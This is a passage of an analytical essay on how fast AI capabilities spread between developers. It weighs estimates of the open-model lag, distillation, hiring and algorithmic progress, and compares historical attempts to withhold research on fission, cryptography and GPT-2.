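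Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method, based on how long tasks take a person, and estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla estimates that the length for open models has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast deserves little weight, because Mozilla advocates open models and small changes in either rate would move the date a long way.

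Government evaluators have found larger gaps on some measures. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months in how well models carry out cyberattacks, down from six to 10 through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

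| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model on a general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Daily average on a general index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
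| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't release some of their strongest models. Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score internally well before releasing a model that could reach it.

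### How capabilities spread without papers

The gap of three or four months is between products, so it doesn't measure how long a paper takes to have an effect. Amazon and Moonshot can read the same papers, and Amazon has far more chips, yet Amazon's model was about three months further behind. The gap must therefore also depend on skill, on how much each company invests in an open-weight model, and on what it chooses to release. Developers can also catch up in several ways that don't involve reading anyone's research.

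A company can download the parameters of a model that somebody else has released, continue the training and sell the result without knowing how the original developer made the model. Using such a model is cheaper still. Cottier estimated in 2022 that one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model similar to GPT-3, could produce 150 million words in a day for about $240 of compute. Even the largest realistic deployment would cost about a fifth as much as developing the model.

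Distillation passes on a model's ability by training another model on its answers. In DeepSeek's experiments, this worked much better than applying the reinforcement learning that had made the stronger model good. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the mathematics competition after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate answers from R1. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and other institutions built a capable reasoning model using only 1,000 examples, with reasoning copied from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

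Outsiders can seldom tell how much a company relies on distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained some text from OpenAI's models. The Decoder links Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattack tests to similar allegations. Distillation could cause such results, because a distilled model learns mainly about the subjects on which its developer questioned the stronger model. The results could also be poor because the developer put little effort into cybersecurity.

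Independent rediscovery would close some of the gap even if nobody published or copied anything. If rediscovery took about six months, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, it could not by itself explain a gap of three or four months. The comparison is loose because many more people now work on large models, and a later idea may be easier to find than the one behind GPT-3.

People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, traced the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists. Three years after completing their doctorates, about 5% of the class of 2005 worked at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, compared with 11% of the class of 2020. The share in tenure-track university posts, which can lead to a permanent position, fell from 26% to 15%.

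Publishing helps companies find these people. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose first submission to ICLR, a leading AI conference, was accepted with similar authors whose submission was rejected. The comparison is informative because decisions on borderline papers involve a lot of luck. In an experiment at another leading conference, a second review rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Acceptance at ICLR raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. A paper can therefore spread knowledge both when people read it and when a company hires its author, who can also explain what the paper left out.

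The study's six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and it does not follow people who leave one leading AI laboratory for another. Those moves probably spread unpublished methods more than hiring new graduates does, since the person leaving may know which experiments failed and why, while a new graduate mostly brings general skill.

Researchers who join the large companies publish less after they move. Five years later, they were producing about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track posts, and about 46% fewer AI papers. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this removes roughly 1,000 AI papers a year from the public record. They treat the number with caution because some researchers may publish unusually often just before moving, to attract an offer. However, researchers who moved produced more of the most influential AI papers, those in the top tenth by citations,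 though they produced fewer such papers in the rest of computer science.

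## How much AI progress comes from shared ideas and how much from private ones

Unpublished work gives a company an advantage only if it contains methods that outsiders lack and cannot quickly find. Outsiders can't count those methods directly, but researchers can estimate how fast methods improve across the whole field and check whether some developers consistently get better results than others from the same compute.

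### Progress as saved compute

Researchers usually measure an improvement in methods by the compute it saves. If developers once needed 30 units of compute to reach a certain score and now need 10, their methods have become three times as efficient. A developer's *effective compute* is its actual compute multiplied by this gain.

The threefold annual improvement in the earlier calculations comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard scaling law:

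L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*L* is the model's loss, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the error that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more in later years, and estimated the annual growth that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. In the published version, the uncertainty range is two to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

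Other methods give similar or higher rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists central estimates from threefold to about twentyfold. Its author, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure because it tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, usually after a larger model has reached it.

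For a paper like the one in the earlier calculation, this uncertainty changes the estimate by less than a month. Publishing an idea that cut training compute 1.3-fold brought AGI forward by about 1.2 months if rivals would never have found it themselves. With Ho's range, the estimate is 0.6 to 1.4 months.

The estimates also count better data as progress in "algorithms". *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), by Patel and Han, tests data and model design separately. They took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

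This experiment used only public material, so it is good evidence that developers can make substantial progress with shared resources alone. Much of the gain came from text collections that a developer can download and use without reading a paper about them. But the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models. They also point out that new designs often made very large training runs possible, a benefit that isn't counted when progress is measured by compute saved.

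### Separating shared from private progress

Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, so their estimate cannot separate public knowledge from trade secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight, and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their regression is:

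ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is a model's score and *c* is its training compute. The term δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer, and ε is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

The estimate for β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score 69%. β also converts the other terms into equivalent compute. For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, δ is 0.692 higher than for those released before October 2023, so shared progress was worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year,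 close to the earlier estimate. But the 7.5-fold gain was not a steady trend, because δ was already 0.702 in the period between them and nearly all the measured gain came early.

Mertens and colleagues then asked what had improved the best models, and what had let small models reach a modest score of 15%. The table gives each factor's contribution to the change in ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), with some rounding.

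| Factor | Best model, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%, from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By one estimate, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, methods matter much more. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the main developers. Shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally to that drop.

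The frontier result depends on a third-party guess that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still three times that of shared progress. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models whose compute estimates came from this source, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model and the contribution of compute fell to 1.5, about twice that of shared progress. Compute still contributes the most in both cases, but its lead is less certain than it would seem from the 80 to 90% figure.

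### What the developer term contains

According to the paper's introduction, differences between developers explain 14 to 18% of the variation in scores, and they explain up to 34% in some of the paper's narrower samples. Shared progress explains 3 to 10%. An idea that everyone uses cannot explain why two models released in the same month differ, so the smaller share doesn't mean that shared ideas are less valuable than private ones.

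The developer term is also a poor measure of secrets. It includes anything that makes one company's models consistently better for their size, such as good data, skilled engineers, or tuning the models to do well on this kind of test. It also includes help from a larger "teacher" model, which a rival would still need even with a full description of the training method. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. But Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text that other models had written. The calculation leaves out the compute that went into those other models, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency comes from them.

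For DeepSeek, by contrast, the study understates efficiency, because it overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute about 18-fold. It calculates compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, and its figure for DeepSeek-V3 fits only if *N* is all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion used for each token. The study puts DeepSeek's efficiency at only 2.3 times that of small developers, partly because this calculation doesn't count the compute saved by the model's mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek had published.

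The estimates are least certain for the companies with the most secrets. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the margin of error runs from one-fifth to about 500 times. The developer term is also fixed for the whole period, so if a company keeps a new method secret for six months, much of the benefit is counted in the term for individual models instead of the developer's. The term for individual models explains between 32 and 47% of the variation. Within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

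The study's data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, and they publish little about how much compute those stages use. The study is therefore decent evidence that compute drove progress at the frontier up to early 2025, but weak evidence about how much private knowledge matters now.

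### Cheap to discover, expensive to exploit

Organizations with much less compute than the largest companies can also produce useful ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the first stage of training for Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, and a similar share needed no more total compute than the training of GPT-2.

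At the speed assumed earlier, eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" in less than four hours, and those for DeepSeek's method of balancing its experts in about ten days. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training because they only made the same calculation run faster or use less memory. Engineers could check that the results matched without training a whole model, although some of these methods needed many chips at once.

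Academic researchers produced seven of the 36 innovations. DeepSeek produced only five of the 17 in its model and took the rest from other groups' published work. This is direct evidence that a leading developer can rely heavily on shared ideas. However, the list could not include secrets, because Barnett built it from papers that the two developers cited. He also left out failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale, so finding these ideas took more compute than he counted. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

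An idea that takes few resources to discover may still be of little use to a small group. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with and without various improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. Someone who adopts ten published improvements should therefore expect to save much less compute than multiplying the reported savings would suggest.

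The transformer was different, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In the experiments it rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

- 352-fold from the transformer
- 3.7-fold from DeepMind's 2022 paper on model size and data, known as Chinchilla
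- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

For a small model of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold.

The extrapolation is very long, because the largest LSTM experiments used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a leading model in 2023. A small error in the slope would therefore change the total a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test data, later stages of training or anything invented after 2023. But the pattern is plausible. If it holds, part of the threefold annual rate may come from developers buying more chips and getting more out of one 2017 paper, rather than from new ideas, and withholding new papers would not slow that part.

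In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) draws on both studies to argue that a group with eight H100s can test many ideas with little chance of being found by an inspector, but often cannot tell which ideas will work in a large model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. Inventors who could test the method only at small scale might see a minor improvement and miss the major one that a company with enough chips would find.

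A university group can therefore publish an idea that helps the largest companies far more than it helps other universities. The readers who matter most for the arrival of AGI are the few developers that can test the idea at full scale. These developers also reveal a lot when they publish their results. The main advice in the Chinchilla paper fits in one sentence, but by Barnett's figures, the experiments behind it would have taken eight H100s about a year. Readers got that advice without running the experiments, and it was most useful to those training the largest models.

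### Whether shared ideas let smaller developers catch up

The gap between developers can persist even when they share ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that companies with plenty of compute also copy from those with less. If both sides adopt an idea that doubles efficiency, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. A company that copies a method also has to run its own training, which may take three months, while its rivals keep improving. According to the article, copying and distillation together are unlikely to make up for having ten times less compute.

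DeepSeek-V3 is a partial counterexample. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.8 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, but Llama performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek's ideas made up for its smaller amount of compute, but only because Meta had not used the same ideas, which it could do once DeepSeek published its methods.

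The answer also depends on whether the goal is to reach a certain level or to stay ahead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two programmers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in between. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually do almost as well as expensive ones for this programmer. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task, and expensive models can stay ahead at that indefinitely.

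For many kinds of misuse, a model only has to reach a fixed level of ability. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach that level by two-thirds each year, matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $1.2 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Shared progress can therefore put a dangerous ability within reach of many groups while doing little to change who builds the first AGI.

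### How far ahead insiders are

Another way to value private knowledge is to ask how much an outsider would learn by joining a leading AI company. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that a job at one would be about as informative as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The median answer from company staff he asked was similar, but he did not run a proper survey.

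Shlegeris considers methods and model designs the least important part of what insiders know. He doubts that the companies have many large secrets, partly because open-weight models are only a few months behind. He concedes that open-weight developers are further behind in their methods than this gap suggests, because of distillation. Insiders also learn mostly about their own company, and sometimes only about their own part of it.

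People who favour tighter security may reply that leaked insights could save a rival years. RAND did not put a value on a theft, so no comparable estimate supports that claim. But the claim is about engineers trying to build a competing model, who need details such as the exact mixture of training data and the settings of a training run. Shlegeris, who already hears a lot of industry gossip, wants to know what would help him make AI safer and can ignore those details.

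The claims also use different units: the years of ordinary progress an insight is worth can exceed the time a competitor would save if it leaked. Epoch AI puts the early advantage of reasoning models at roughly a tenfold saving in compute on some tests, which is about two years of ordinary progress at threefold a year. Shlegeris reports that OpenAI had an early version by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after that. If DeepSeek had obtained the method in November 2023, it could have gained at most 14 months.

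A leak could save more time for a company that has plenty of chips but poor methods. If its methods were a tenth as efficient as the leader's and it could adopt everything in the leaked files, it would skip about two years of progress, assuming efficiency triples each year. In practice it would save less, because it could have caught up partly by reading papers and hiring people, and because some of the leader's advantage lies in data and skill.

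Leaked research can save a rival more work than time. Suppose a leaked log lets a rival skip six failed projects that would each have taken a team four months. That is two years of work for one team, but if six teams would have done the projects at once, the rival's next model arrives only four months sooner. The rival can still use the freed staff and chips for other research.

Shlegeris expects the insiders' lead to shrink in the near term, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. He thinks the lead could grow again if one company's AI systems greatly speed up its research and the company keeps the best ones for internal use. A two-month lead would then also represent much more progress than it does today.

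## What happened when researchers withheld their work

Researchers and governments have often tried to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. Some of their records are now open, so historians can compare what they withheld with what their rivals found anyway. Physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission around 1940, the American government restricted cryptography from the 1970s to 2000, and OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019. Many AI companies now disclose less than they did a few years ago, mostly to protect their business.

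### Fission papers, 1939–1946

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction could follow, and possibly a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and had already failed to persuade British colleagues to keep such work private. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructed Szilard's second attempt from the physicists' letters and from interviews.

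Szilard and several other refugees proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, while the journals delayed printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, who led the work at Columbia University, thought publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to accept a majority decision against it. Leading British physicists promised their support, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused.

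Joliot favoured openness on principle. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep such an unusual agreement, and he feared that a group that lost credit for its discoveries would struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. His telegram gave another reason: an American laboratory had already told the press about its results. That laboratory had in fact observed a different, harmless effect, so a misunderstanding helped to defeat the plan. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, also traces the refusal to an American publication.

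On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate that splitting a uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments. In Germany, three scientists sent the authorities two letters between them. Weart concludes that the note set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

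One group had defeated an agreement that the others supported, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Joliot's decision was reasonable given what he knew. Like Fermi and Niels Bohr, he expected that nobody would build a bomb for many years, because he assumed it would need tons of natural uranium.

Secrecy became easier once the war began. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. In June the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step towards that element because they had not noticed its connection with fission, so a rule that relied on authors to recognise dangerous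 work would not have prevented this.

Protests over the Berkeley paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to organise a voluntary review system. Journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a small group. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government help.

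This secrecy may have kept Germany from building a reactor. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is unusually good evidence that withholding one result can deprive a rival of something important. But Germany's programme had other weaknesses. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian describes a divided scientific community and says that Werner Heisenberg asked for only a very small sum when the armaments minister offered support in 1942.

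Soviet physicists worked out much of the science themselves. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton estimated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain in 1940 after wondering whether he should. With a secret memorandum based on the same paper, Peierls and Otto Frisch persuaded the British government to investigate a bomb.

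The absence of fission papers from Western journals also revealed that the research had become secret. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, describes how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission. He correctly inferred that their scientists were working in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Bostrom warned that secrecy could create this kind of attention hazard.

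Flerov's letter may not have made much difference. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought only that it might have played some role. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the project in The New York Review of Books, Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, but it remained small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, which persuaded him far more than any paper or gap in the journals had. By Holloway's estimate, the project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000.

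The Soviet Union then took four years to test a bomb, about as long as the United States had taken, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American design. Khariton's team could not be sure the description was reliable, so they had to check all of it. War damage and a shortage of uranium also slowed them. Fuchs had also passed on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be misleading. Pais recalls Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American laboratory, hoping that Fuchs had told the Soviets everything he knew about that weapon, because the information would set them back by years. A company that obtained a rival's files on AI training would have the same difficulty telling good ideas from abandoned ones, although it could test many of them on small models.

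Two reports on the discovery of plutonium went unpublished for about five years. The *Physical Review* received them in early 1941 and was preparing to print them in March 1946, along with 16 other letters and articles, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, wrote that further delay would do "actual harm" by interfering with research. The discoverers kept their credit, and two of them, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

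### The Atomic Energy Act and the hydrogen bomb

After the war the United States replaced this voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which carried the death penalty for some offences. The Act restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government had released the data. Many people read this as covering ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves, which would then be secret from the moment someone had them.

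Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes an early test of secrecy controls. Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, gave seminars about it in 1945 and turned them into a book. They used only public sources, as did the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment two decades later. One chapter described a detonation method that the government still considered secret.

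Reviewers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory saw that asking for a precise deletion would confirm which passage was right. One of them urged the government to say only that the book did not involve its work. Officials objected to the section anyway, and the Pennsylvania scientists agreed to drop it. The method remained classified until 1951, but by then the Soviet Union, the country the deletion was chiefly meant to stop, had already tested a bomb that used it.

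Scientists who had worked on the bomb opposed this kind of control. They argued that secrecy would slow Soviet physicists only slightly, since they could discover the same facts themselves, while the loss of open communication would badly harm American science. Their claim about delay is hard to test because the Soviet Union also got information through espionage.

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the journalist Howard Morland, had spent two years reading public sources and questioning physicists and former laboratory staff. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin banned publication of the technical parts. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized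 country "by-pass blind alleys" in developing one. He also accepted that an article drawn partly from public facts could reveal something new, because it takes skill to recognise which facts are relevant.

Warren saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He admitted that a mistaken ban would seriously damage press freedom, but a court could correct that mistake, whereas nobody could reverse a nuclear war. People who favour restraint in AI research make much the same argument about extinction. The argument depends on how likely publication is to contribute to the disaster, which Warren did not estimate.

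The defendants later showed that officials had mistakenly declassified two secret reports, at least one of which contained the same concepts, and that the reports had therefore been on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. In June, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the ban. Warren wrote that whether the mistake had given away the secret was a matter of "conjecture", because he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had obtained the information.

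The lawsuit encouraged other people to reveal what the government was trying to hide. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that gave away the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in another letter. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped the case a day after a Madison newspaper published a classified letter in full. The appeal was dismissed on 1 October, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and Morland's article came out in November. No appeals court had decided whether the government could classify an idea that a private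 citizen had worked out.

Publication seems to have done little harm. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace* (2008), notes that no new country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. He concludes that building one also required materials, experience with simpler atomic bombs, and a large industry. But some of Morland's allies thought publication had not helped their cause, and a former arms-control official argued that it had not increased public scrutiny or pressure for disarmament.

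### Cryptography, 1970s–2000

Cryptography, the science of codes, was harder to restrict because banks and software companies needed it too. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had little outside competition before the 1970s. US export law treated encryption as a weapon. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its members might break this law by publishing papers or speaking at conferences. In 1981 a panel set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them, much as physicists had sent theirs to Breit.

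Two discoveries from this period stayed secret for very different lengths of time. One was public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, worked out a practical method in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, and the following year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ's secrecy therefore delayed public knowledge of the method by less than four years, although GCHQ did not reveal its own discovery until 1997.

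The other discovery, *differential cryptanalysis*, stayed secret for about 16 years. It is a way of attacking a code by studying how small differences between messages change the encrypted result. IBM engineers found it by 1974 while designing the code that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew of it and wanted it kept secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in Israel and published it in 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that the company had already known about it.

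This secrecy protected a powerful method for breaking codes, but it left other designers unable to defend against that method. The Japanese code FEAL, introduced in 1987, was very weak against it. Outsiders also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the American standard, because nobody would explain parts of its design. Those parts actually strengthened the standard against the secret attack. The critics were right, however, that its key was too short, and people eventually broke the code by trying every possible key.

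Separate export rules mostly restricted products. In the 1990s American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days with spare computing time. American companies therefore had to sell foreign customers weaker encryption than those customers could already get from other programs, including Phil Zimmermann's PGP, which had spread over the internet since 1991.

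Software also kept supporting the weak keys after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could therefore trick many browsers and websites into using short keys from the 1990s. American users were vulnerable too.

The export rules treated printed and electronic textbooks differently. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online to show students how computers work. Exporting such code required a licence for almost every destination (Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told Junger that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but that an electronic version might need one if it contained the controlled code. Supporters of PGP took advantage of this difference by printing the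 program's source code in books, shipping the books abroad legally, and scanning the pages back into computers.

Courts never clearly settled whether the government could impose such rules. A federal trial court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. EFF (1999), the digital-rights group that supported him, noted that a three-judge appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999. But that September the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1999). The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion is therefore not a binding precedent, although people often cite the case as having established that computer code is protected speech.

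Junger's case produced a firmer ruling in April 2000, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the newly relaxed version. A government that wanted to restrict AI papers or code would therefore have to justify treating them differently from other speech, but neither case establishes that it would lose.

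### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper describing the model and released a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam or abuse automatically. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would encourage other developers to discuss when to publish. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

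Other groups soon built their own versions. The University of Washington's Grover had about as many parameters as the full GPT-2. On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, released one. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000.

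Withholding therefore kept a full-sized model from the general public for 189 days. OpenAI waited another 75 days to release its own, although anyone could already download a similar one. As with Szilard's agreement, one release was enough to end the others' restraint. But persuasion worked on Connor Leahy, a student who had also tried to replicate the model. He planned to release his version, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

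In November OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. The company concluded that coordination among developers was difficult but possible, and that releasing a model in stages gave people time to study it.

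The delay may have prevented misuse by giving people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse more than two months after the Brown release. This slightly favours the second explanation, although spam and disinformation from a language model would be hard to identify.

During the delay, researchers who were not OpenAI's partners could not examine the full model for bias or test detectors on it. The delay also brought the model a great deal of publicity, because newspapers described it as too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of using safety to attract attention, and a later developer with a more dangerous model could have found it harder to get a warning taken seriously.

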